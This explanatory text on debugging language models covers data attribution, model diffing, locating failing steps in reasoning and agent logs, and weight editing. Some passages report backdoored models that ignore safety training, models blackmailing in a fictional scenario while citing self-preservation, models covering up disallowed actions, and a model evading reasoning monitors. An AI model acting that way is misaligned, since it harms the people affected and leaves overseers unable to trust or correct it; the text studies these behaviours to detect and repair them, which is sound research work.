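Méloux and colleagues' standard applies to any of these labels. If "adds John" is right, suppressing the neuron should make "John" less likely in other wrong answers about unrelated people, and should do so more than suppressing a random neuron that is equally active. If a rival label such as "authors of Gospels" is right, suppressing the neuron should affect answers about Luke and Mark but not answers about password crackers, so one experiment can distinguish the two labels. If several neurons pass the same test, the engineer has no grounds for attributing the error to only one of them.

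## Tracing a fault to training data or a stage of training

An engineer who finds the neurons behind a wrong answer still doesn't know why training made them that way. If bad examples caused the fault, the next model trained on the same data will probably have it too.

Finding the stage of training at which a fault appeared is usually easier than finding the training examples that caused it. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and an engineer can run the same test on any of them. If the failure persists once it has appeared, the engineer can find where it began among 1,000 checkpoints in about ten tests by halving the remaining range each time.

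Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes the checkpoints and training data of its Olmo language models. In September 2026 it described how Goodfire had used them to investigate a safety problem that arose in preference training. This stage uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled as better. It improved Olmo's general abilities but also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. A preference dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, and an engineer has to work out which ones were responsible.

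### Influence functions

The direct way to find out whether an example caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for every example would take as many training runs as there are examples. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from a single trained model. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, they estimate how the model's predictions would change if one example counted very slightly more in training:

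influence of z on φ = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example and φ is a number that measures the behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows any measure that changes smoothly with the weights, such as the total loss on a set of test answers. The formula has three terms:

- ∇L(z) is the slope of the loss on z with respect to each weight. Training on z pushes the weights in the opposite direction.
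- H, the Hessian, is a table of the curvature of the average training loss. High curvature means that the other examples strongly resist a change in the weights, so dividing by it (the H⁻¹) turns the push from z into a distance moved.
- ∇φ is the slope of the behaviour with respect to each weight, which turns that movement into a change in behaviour.

With n training examples, multiplying the influence by −1/n estimates the effect of removing z.

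Suppose a network with one weight, w, multiplies its input by w. Ten training examples all have the input 1. Nine have the right answer, 2, and one has the wrong answer, 12. The average squared error is smallest when w is the average answer, 3, so the network responds to the input 2 with 6 instead of 4. Let φ be that output. It rises by 2 when w rises by 1, so ∇φ is 2. The slope of the loss on the bad example is 2 × (3 − 12) = −18, and the curvature of the average loss is 2:

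influence = −2 × ½ × (−18) = 18

Removing the bad example should therefore change the output by −18/10 = −1.8, from 6 to 4.2. Retraining without it gives 4. The estimate is slightly off because the formula treats the removal as a tiny change, but the example is a tenth of the data. Each good example has an influence of only −2, compared with 18 for the bad one, so the bad one stands out.

The exact calculation is impossible for a large model because H has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 64 billion billion entries, which would take up about 128 million terabytes at two bytes each. The formula also assumes that training continued until no small change in the weights would lower the average loss, but developers normally stop training a large model before then.

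*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists the main ways around these problems:

- Some methods simplify H, for example by ignoring interactions between weights in different layers.
- Others project each gradient onto a much shorter list of numbers. Shrinking gradients from 8 billion numbers to 8,192 would let an engineer store a million of them in about 16 gigabytes.
- A third group follows the course of training. At several checkpoints, these methods estimate how much a training step on z would have changed φ, and add up the results.
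- The most direct approach is to retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and compare the models that saw z with those that did not. This takes a lot of computing, so it suits small models best.

### Whether removing the flagged data removes the fault

The clearest evidence that attribution works comes from faults that researchers planted. For one test in *DATE-LM* (2025), they corrupted training data, for example by giving Canada instead of Italy as the country where the cheese caciocavallo was created. The resulting model could also give Canada as the country where Pietro Ferrero, an Italian, died. The researchers removed the ten highest-ranked training examples for each such entity, retrained, and averaged the results over five runs. Removing the examples chosen by attribution lowered the rate of false answers more than removing those chosen by simpler baselines.

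This is a favourable case, because the bad examples contain the error explicitly and removing a few of them can make a difference. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that in other language-model experiments, influence estimates have corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers deleted or reweighted the data. Duplication may be one reason. If fifty near-copies contain the same false claim, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each could correctly receive a low score even though together they cause the fault.

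Deletion may also be the wrong repair. If a model had a bad habit before fine-tuning, deleting the examples that strengthened it doesn't teach the model to behave better. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* therefore compares deletion with rewriting the answers in the same flagged examples. Earlier researchers who altered influential examples to change a model's behaviour got reliable results only with image models. In language models, the effects faded with longer training.

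A high score can also be misleading about what an example taught. If a model gives dangerous advice about ibuprofen, the highest-scoring documents might contain dangerous advice, or they might simply be about ibuprofen. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier studies of pretraining data did not explicitly check whether the top examples had the property that mattered. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, beat gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and lost to them on others. The lack of an explicit check may help explain these conflicting results. It makes sense to try a keyword search first, since it takes far less computing, and then retrain without the flagged examples to check the result.

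Goodfire's work on Olmo is closer to real debugging because nobody had planted the fault. The researchers traced part of the increase in harmful compliance to preference pairs in which the preferred response encouraged it and the rejected response discouraged it. They then tested whether targeted changes could reduce the problem without losing the gains in general ability. Their method can also predict the effects of preference data before a full training run. For example, it predicted that training would make Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, a change that developers would be unlikely to test for.

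### Comparing a model before and after

Influence functions need the training data, which outsiders rarely have. Model diffing compares the internals of a model before and after a stage of training, so it needs only those two versions. It can also show what changed even when nobody knows what behaviour to look for.

A crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the original and fine-tuned models together, can help identify concepts that fine-tuning introduced. Each of its latents has one direction in the original model and another in the fine-tuned model. If a latent's direction in the original has almost no length, the concept appears to be new, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that this can be misleading. For example, the original model might represent a polite refusal by combining "polite" and "refusal", while the crosscoder gives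 the fine-tuned model a single latent for both. The latent would look new although the concept is old, and an engineer could wrongly blame fine-tuning for it.

Crosscoders can also miss a real difference between two models. Only a limited number of latents can be active at a time, and concepts common to both models tend to use them, so a small change from narrow fine-tuning may not be represented by any latent. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves 80% of the latents for differences and adds a loss term that rewards capturing them.

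Researchers can compare two models' weights directly, without choosing any text to run through the models. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and finds the directions in which they differ most, which corresponded to newly learned behaviours. Some of the test models had backdoors, secret triggers that made them ignore their safety training. Monitoring for activations along the new directions stopped up to 100% of the attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of other inputs. At ten million uses a day, a rate just below 1.2% would produce almost 120,000 false alarms. The method also revealed what developers had concentrated on when fine-tuning several published models, such as marketing strategies in one case.

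### The Activation Difference Lens

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used this to find out what models had learned without seeing their fine-tuning data. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, works as follows:

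1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts and record the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, then average the differences over all the texts. This leaves one average difference for each of the five positions.
3. Insert each average difference into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a token, and see which tokens it predicts.
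4. Add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, and see what it writes.

One test model had learned to favour cats from training only on sequences of numbers. In the third step, its ten highest-ranked tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In the fourth, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by offering a cosy cat coffee.

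The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had trained on bad advice that also caused emergent misalignment, six had learned to hide a word in a guessing game, and one had learned to favour cats. Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. For comparison, another GPT-5 agent could question the models but did not see the activation differences.

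| Agent | Questions allowed | Found the broad purpose | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 30% is a better guide than the 91% to how often the agent could find what an engineer needs for debugging. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent only had to identify cake baking as the subject to count as finding the broad purpose. An engineer would need to know which beliefs were false.

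Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces were a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference direction with the original model's. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much in fine-tuning that replacing activations along almost any direction did some harm.

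Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents also weakened the traces significantly, which supports the same explanation. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score no longer exceeded the level for identifying the broad subject. However, some models also learned the false facts less well, which may account for part of the reduction.

Researchers often test debugging tools on narrowly fine-tuned models because they know what fault they planted. Minder and colleagues warn that such models may be unrealistically easy to interpret. When they applied the method to ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and aims, they found little or no trace of that training. Models adapted to a broader field gave intermediate results. This is fairly direct evidence that a broad stage of training is harder to diagnose than a narrow one, although broad training may also have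 no single purpose to find.

### Neurons that fine-tuning reuses

Engineers can't read latents or average differences directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They studied models with backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had picked up a preference from apparently unrelated data.

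The neurons involved in the trained behaviours reused functions they had learned in pretraining. This fits earlier research, cited by Minder and colleagues, in which fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing abilities rather than creating new ones. In the model that favoured cats, for example, fine-tuning would probably make existing cat neurons more active or influential, and an auditor could then identify the change from descriptions of those neurons in the original model.

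Shone and Dunlap used this to build auditing methods that start from the weights, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Unlike a crosscoder, the neurons need no extra training. But all these faults were planted, and two of the three kinds are among those that Minder and colleagues found easy to read, so the neurons may be less helpful after broad training.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has made finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour a priority, partly because Anthropic's models and others have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. This work may produce more evidence from real faults. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on finding which features of the situation led the model to act, so tracing the training data may supply only part of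 the explanation.

### Data that looks harmless

Developers can try to prevent faults by screening training data, for example by having a language model read each document and reject the bad ones. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *GhostBusters*, say this can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents. It fails when the cause is spread so thinly that no single document looks wrong, as when sequences of numbers teach a model to favour cats.

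The problem also arises in distillation, where developers train a student model on a teacher model's responses. Rosser and colleagues describe work by Conmy in which students inherited negative emotion, political censorship and a tendency to blackmail. Filtering out the documents that obviously displayed a trait did not reliably keep the student from acquiring it.

A model can learn a fault from training examples even if a person reading them would miss it. Suppose each example pushes the model towards the fault by 0.05 on average, and random differences between examples have a standard deviation of 1. The push is almost undetectable in a single example, but averaging 10,000 independent examples reduces the random variation to 0.01, one-fifth of the push. Training adds up the pushes in a similar way.

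Methods that compare whole datasets or whole models have a better chance of detecting such a fault. Rosser and colleagues identified a planted trait using GradDiff, a method that does not require knowing the trait in advance. Their experiment used both poisoned and clean data from teacher models. An engineer investigating a real fault may have no clean dataset for comparison, and may not know which of several teacher models the fault came from.

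## Finding the failing step in written reasoning and agent logs

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the software around an agent logs its messages, tool calls and results. An engineer can use these records to find where a run went wrong before searching the weights or the training data. Narrowing a 5,000-token run to one step also gives the engineer a passage short enough to trace through the network's internal computation.

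The failing step can mean either the earliest mistake or the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. If a model makes a mistake in step 3, corrects it in step 5 and makes a fatal error in step 7, the earliest mistake is in step 3 but the decisive error is in step 7.

### Models that grade each step

A step grader, or process reward model, scores each step of a written solution. The first step to score below a chosen threshold counts as the earliest mistake.

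*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested graders on 3,400 solutions that 12 open models had written to mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to olympiad level. One problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign and leads to 28 instead of 152. Up to five experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest mistake in each solution, and the researchers discarded the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of them.

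The benchmark's score combines a, the accuracy on flawed solutions, with b, the accuracy on flawless ones:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A grader that finds a mistake in every solution has b = 0 and so scores 0.

Human labels for training a grader are expensive, so some developers have a program continue a solution many times from each step and label the step with the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Three graders trained in roughly this way scored 27 to 32 out of 100. One that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels scored 56.5, though it started from a different base model. The automatic labels can be wrong, because a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. This happened in 3.5% of the correctly answered school problems and 51.8% of those in the hardest set.

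In 2024, general language models asked to criticise the solutions often did better than the graders. GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. Grader training has improved since then. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a grader trained without step labels scored 8 to 14 points higher than a prompted language model on the benchmark's four parts.

### Restarting the run

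Resampling measures how much a step changed the outcome. Suppose an agent has failed a task and the engineer suspects step 7. Restarting the run 100 times from just before step 7, so that the model writes a new step each time, produces 80 successes. Restarting it 100 times from just after the original step 7 produces 20:

effect of step 7 = 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60

With 100 restarts of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.11, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With ten of each, the margin would be ±0.35. Even with 100, a step that lowered the success rate by only 0.05 would probably go unnoticed.

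A large effect does not prove that step 7 contains a mistake, because the step may correctly choose a method that the model usually fails to carry out. A mistake may also have almost no effect if the model usually notices and corrects it.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. In one example, they asked it how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four to get 20, and its expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it started to convert the number to decimal instead. Its expected accuracy rose sharply, and it eventually reached the right answer, 19. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer, did not reveal the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the useful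 calculation.

Across 20 solutions, sentences where the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to change the answer more than sentences where it did a calculation. An engineer should therefore check the model's choice of approach as well as its arithmetic.

Restarting 100 times from every sentence would generate roughly 30 million tokens for one solution, because these solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Halving the search range each time would take far fewer tokens, but it works reliably only if the chance of success drops once and stays low. In the base-16 example, it fell and then recovered.

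The result of replacing a step can also depend on whether the replacement is handwritten or generated by the model. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to deter models from blackmail in a fictional scenario by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or suggested alternatives. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. An engineer who tests a step with a handwritten replacement could therefore wrongly conclude that the step did not matter.

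### Restoring the agent's surroundings

Restarting an agent is harder because its actions change files, databases and web pages. If step 7 deleted a file, the engineer has to restore both the file and the earlier conversation.

A saved state can be incomplete even when every copy restored from it behaves the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored several identical copies of each state and continued each copy with the same fixed script. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved state left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers.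 Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

The final result of the task was the same in every case, and no language model took part, so the experiment does not show how often such differences would mislead a real investigation. The check that exposed them is simple. Before changing a step, the engineer restarts the run unchanged and compares it with the original. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the problem. An engineer who cannot rerun a commercial model exactly has to compare success rates over many restarts instead.

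### Judges that read the log

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to give the whole log to a language model and ask which step caused the failure. The Who&When benchmark (2025) tests this on 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Each run is labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step.

In one run, a browsing agent retrieved a table of films at step 12. The decisive error came at step 16, when a second agent left out *Demon Slayer* while comparing two rankings. As a result, the team reported five shared films instead of six at step 19.

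Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, built a judge that works in stages. It first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, follows their effects through the map, and chooses the one whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run. The following scores, from October 2026, all use the model GLM-5.2:

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps | Exact step, Who&When Pro |
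|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% |

The first three columns are for Who&When. A judge that reads the whole log at once usually gets close to the failing step but seldom identifies it exactly. That may be enough for an engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but an automatic repair needs the exact step.

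Judges often choose a step that is too late. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, explain that a wrong click may look harmless while the failed retries that follow look terrible. Their method, SOAP, takes a suspicion score for each step from the activations of a small open model, then passes some of the later suspicion back:

new score = own score + γ × (average score of the later steps that depend on it)

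The average gives more weight to later steps with stronger attention to the earlier one. Suppose a wrong click scores 2, and the only later step, a failed retry, scores 5. With γ = 0.8, the click's score rises to 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, while the retry stays at 5, so the method picks the click. Without access to the task's right answer, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of failures by automatically generated teams and 34.5% of those by hand-built teams. The second figure comes from only about 29 runs.

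### Why scores differ between benchmarks

Judges did much better on *Who&When Pro*, whose 12,326 failures come from runs that originally succeeded. Its makers replayed each run exactly up to a chosen step and injected an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that turned success into failure. This identifies the failing step with more certainty than a person reading a log can, but the injection can leave traces.

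In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found such a trace in the runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. The agent's steps after the injected error contained no written reasoning, so choosing the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, found the error in 99.7% of runs. Two open models fine-tuned on labels from these runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, two general models that had not been trained on the labels, started at 58.8% and 57.2% and lost no more than 9 points.

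Deng and colleagues also used general models without such training, so this trace probably explains little of their 80.3%. Injected errors may still be easier to recognise in other ways. On a benchmark that mixes both kinds, Xu and Gao's simple word classifier found 65.7% of injected errors and 20.0% of natural ones. The difference comes partly from the tasks, since all the coding failures were injected. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural failures. The 52.7% on Who&When is the safer estimate for an engineer with a natural failure.

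Labels for natural failures are also less certain. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people label each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for customer-service-style tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for programming tasks averaging 120. Correcting any one of several steps may have made the run succeed, just as some training programs had several correct repairs.

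*Verifying the Verifiers* tested model judges that could execute code, run tests and examine error logs while sorting failed programming runs by cause. The best judge, using GPT-5.2 Codex, had an agreement of 0.83 with human labels, while agreement between people was 0.93. The tools helped some models more than others, and weaker models too often attributed the agent's own failures to a defective task.

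Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that a judge reading a finished log cannot tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They cite an earlier study in which agents often failed to check their work in successful runs too, so a judge might blame a missing check that did not cause the failure. The practical solution is to have a judge propose a few steps that may have caused the failure, then restart the run from each.

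### Reasoning that omits the cause

Every method that uses written reasoning works best when the reasoning is faithful, meaning it includes what drove the answer. Macar and colleagues tested unfaithful reasoning by giving a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the model's chance of choosing that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

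The researchers then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first part of the earlier reasoning, and let it continue 100 times. The more of the earlier reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the hint had biased many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. A grader looking for one bad step could easily miss this kind of influence.

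Written reasoning can also include a reason that had little effect on the decision. In the blackmail scenario, four open models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Models often repeat a deleted idea later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them changed the decision by only 0.001 to 0.003 on a measure of the difference between two sets of outcomes. On the same measure, a fall in success from 80% to 20% would score 0.83. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. An engineer who believed the stated motive might train the model to care less about survival and find that it still used blackmail.

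### Newer models that reveal less

Developers also rely on written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, usually by having another model monitor it, but this has become harder with the newest models. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could catch misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, in The Stack, adds that Astra scored significantly lower on monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output. In one evaluation quoted by Gizmodo, telling Astra about the monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

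According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), safety researchers say Astra seems to do less of its reasoning in visible text, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI found that Astra could evade the monitors, but mostly in tests that instructed it to do so. It found no sign that Astra hid a second line of reasoning inside ordinary text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results make the decline in visible reasoning less alarming as evidence of misconduct, but they do not reveal the reasoning missing from the text.

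When a model writes less reasoning, there are fewer points from which to restart a run. The log of an agent's actions remains, because the agent still has to issue a command to delete a file or send a message. Resampling could show that a run went wrong between reading a file and issuing the next command. If the model wrote nothing in between, finding out why would require examining its activations, as Anthropic already does to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that down.

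## Repairing a model by changing its weights

An engineer who has traced a failure to some training data or to a group of neurons can repair it in several ways. The most thorough is to correct the data and retrain, as IBM did for the model that got indentation wrong. This removes the cause, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, note that retraining a large language model from scratch is often too expensive. Retraining also produces a different network, which may have new faults.

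Fine-tuning on corrected examples takes far less computing, but the model can lose some of what it had learned. In *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to change 2,000 facts reduced its score on a measure of text fluency from 635 to 234. The damage depends on the method and the data. IBM's fine-tuning for database queries, for example, did no harm on general tasks.

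The engineer can also leave the weights alone and add an instruction, a filter, or a store of corrections that the software looks up and inserts into the prompt. This is easy to undo and cannot damage what the weights contain. But the fault remains in the weights, and every product built on the model needs the same addition. Instructions can also have side effects, as Anthropic's instruction limiting the length of replies did.

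Model editing changes selected weights directly to correct one behaviour. Researchers have developed it mostly for facts, which are easy to state and test.

### A layer as a table of keys and values

ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing, changes one layer of ordinary neurons. It treats the layer's output weights, W, as a table. The key, k, is the list of the neurons' activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is what the layer then adds to the residual stream:

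value = W × k

Suppose an engineer wants a model to answer "Italy" instead of "France" when asked where Paris is. Researchers often test editing with false facts like this one, because the model is unlikely to give the new answer already. The edit has three steps:

1. Run the model on the question and record the key for "Paris".
2. Use gradient descent to find a new value, v, that makes "Italy" the probable answer.
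3. Change the weights so that the old key produces the new value.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, give the simplest form of the third step:

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the change needed in the value. Multiplying it by kᵀ, the key written as a row, gives a table of the same shape as W. Mathematicians call this table rank-one because it is the product of one column and one row. Multiplying the new W by k gives exactly v, so the edit always succeeds at this layer.

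The edit also changes the value for any other key, q, that is not at right angles to k:

change for q = (v − Wk) × (k·q) / (k·k)

If the two keys have the same length, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the value for Paris has to change by (4, −2), and the cosine between the keys for Paris and Marseille is 0.3. The value for Marseille then changes by (1.2, −0.6), or 30% as much. The model may still answer "France" for Marseille, because a partial change is often too weak to alter the answer. But suppose the engineer moves four French cities to Italy, one after another. If every pair of keys has a cosine of 0.3 and all the cities need the same change, the value for Marseille receives 76% of that change without being edited.

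The published version of ROME reduces this spillover by accounting for which keys are common in a large body of text. MEMIT, its successor, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It computes weights that balance producing the new values for the edited keys against preserving the values for other keys.

### Protecting other knowledge

AlphaEdit tries to avoid this trade-off by allowing only changes that have no effect on a chosen set of keys. Fang and colleagues collect the keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and calculate a projection, P, that removes the part of any update that would affect them.

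In the example, protecting Marseille means subtracting from the Paris key its component along the Marseille key. The remainder is at right angles to the Marseille key, so an update built from it leaves Marseille's value unchanged. The update has to be about 5% larger than without this protection to change Paris by the full amount. If the two keys had a cosine of 0.99, it would have to be seven times as large, which could change the values of keys that are not on the protected list.

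The protection is only approximate. A key in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 numbers, so 100,000 protected keys generally leave no direction completely free. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if the protected keys extend very little along it. They then made 2,000 edits to the model and tested whether it gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, whether it did so when the question was reworded, and whether it still favoured the right answer for neighbouring subjects, such as Marseille.

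| Method | New answer favoured | Reworded question | Neighbours still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 46.6% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

A model that had lost all its knowledge would favour the new answer about half the time by chance, so ROME's 64.4% is a poor result. AlphaEdit did much better, but it still lost about a quarter of the right answers about neighbours. Its proof that protected knowledge stays unchanged covers only the protected keys, which may not have included the neighbours. AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT depends on the model. On GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, MEMIT reached 98.6% on the first test and AlphaEdit reached 99.8%.

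Suresh and Hariharan repeated the experiment and obtained almost the same figures, but the edited models often generated incoherent text. They could not establish whether the edits or a bug in the published code caused this. Either way, an engineer should read what an edited model writes and not rely on comparing two probabilities.

AlphaEdit also failed on two of the five further models tested. It had almost no effect on Phi-3, possibly because that model combines weight tables that AlphaEdit's code treats as separate. It also failed on Gemma 2, which rescales each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. This probably breaks the assumption that a change in the value carries through unaltered.

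### Many edits in succession

A developer who corrects faults as users report them will edit the same model again and again. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 edits, and measured how often each model favoured the new answers:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
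| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models performed at chance. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by the end. Its score on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, so correcting facts can create a safety fault that testing those facts would not reveal.

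Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit and MEMIT both failed after 2,000 successive edits to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. When they made all the edits at once, starting from the original weights, editing still worked at 10,000.

An example with two edits shows why making them one at a time gives a different result from making them together. Suppose the keys for Paris and Lyon have the same length and a cosine of 0.3, and both values need to rise by 10. Editing Paris first raises its value by 10 and Lyon's by 3. Raising Lyon's value by the remaining 7 then adds another 2.1 to Paris's, which ends up 12.1 higher than it started. Solving for both edits at once raises each value by exactly 10, and the total change to the weights is about 10% smaller.

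These errors accumulate over thousands of edits. Liu and colleagues derived upper limits on how far the weights can drift. The limit grows linearly with the number of edits if each edit ignores earlier ones, as in MEMIT, and logarithmically if each edit takes the keys of earlier edits into account, as in AlphaEdit. The limit does not grow if all the edits are made at once.

Their remedy is a formula that updates the weights one edit at a time but gives the same result, apart from rounding errors, as solving for all the edits together. It does this by keeping a running summary of all earlier keys. A developer could get the same result by storing every correction and solving for them all again from the original weights, but this would take more storage and computing.

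Other recent methods also last longer. *More Edits, More Stable* reports that three editors, StableEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit, largely preserved general abilities over long sequences of edits while other editors collapsed. *HiEdit* (2026) edits different layers for different facts, and after 20,000 edits the model still answered correctly about both early and recent ones. The collapse at 2,000 to 5,000 edits is therefore a limit of particular methods.

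### Editing where the fault was found

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer ROME should edit. They assumed that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, used ROME to replace the fact at each of them, and scored the edit as follows:

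rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

P is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or 0.99.

The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, edits were slightly less successful on facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet ROME and MEMIT can change facts successfully in layers 4–9.

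The 94.7% is less informative than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably came from the difference between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. But ROME's success at almost every layer tested is still good evidence against the assumption. Hase and colleagues also found similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success.

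They then designed a task as close as possible to causal tracing, in which the edit has to restore the right answer after noise has obscured the subject. On this task, tracing did help predict which edits would succeed, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

### Why the two places differ

An edit can change a model's answer without removing the old one. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and the next token depends on the total. Suppose layer 17 adds 5 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 6 add 8 to the score for "Portland". The answer changes, although layer 17 still does what it did before. A good place for such an edit is where the input has a distinctive key, so that it affects few other inputs, and where later layers pass the change on. Causal tracing does not measure how distinctive the key is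 or whether later layers will pass on the change.

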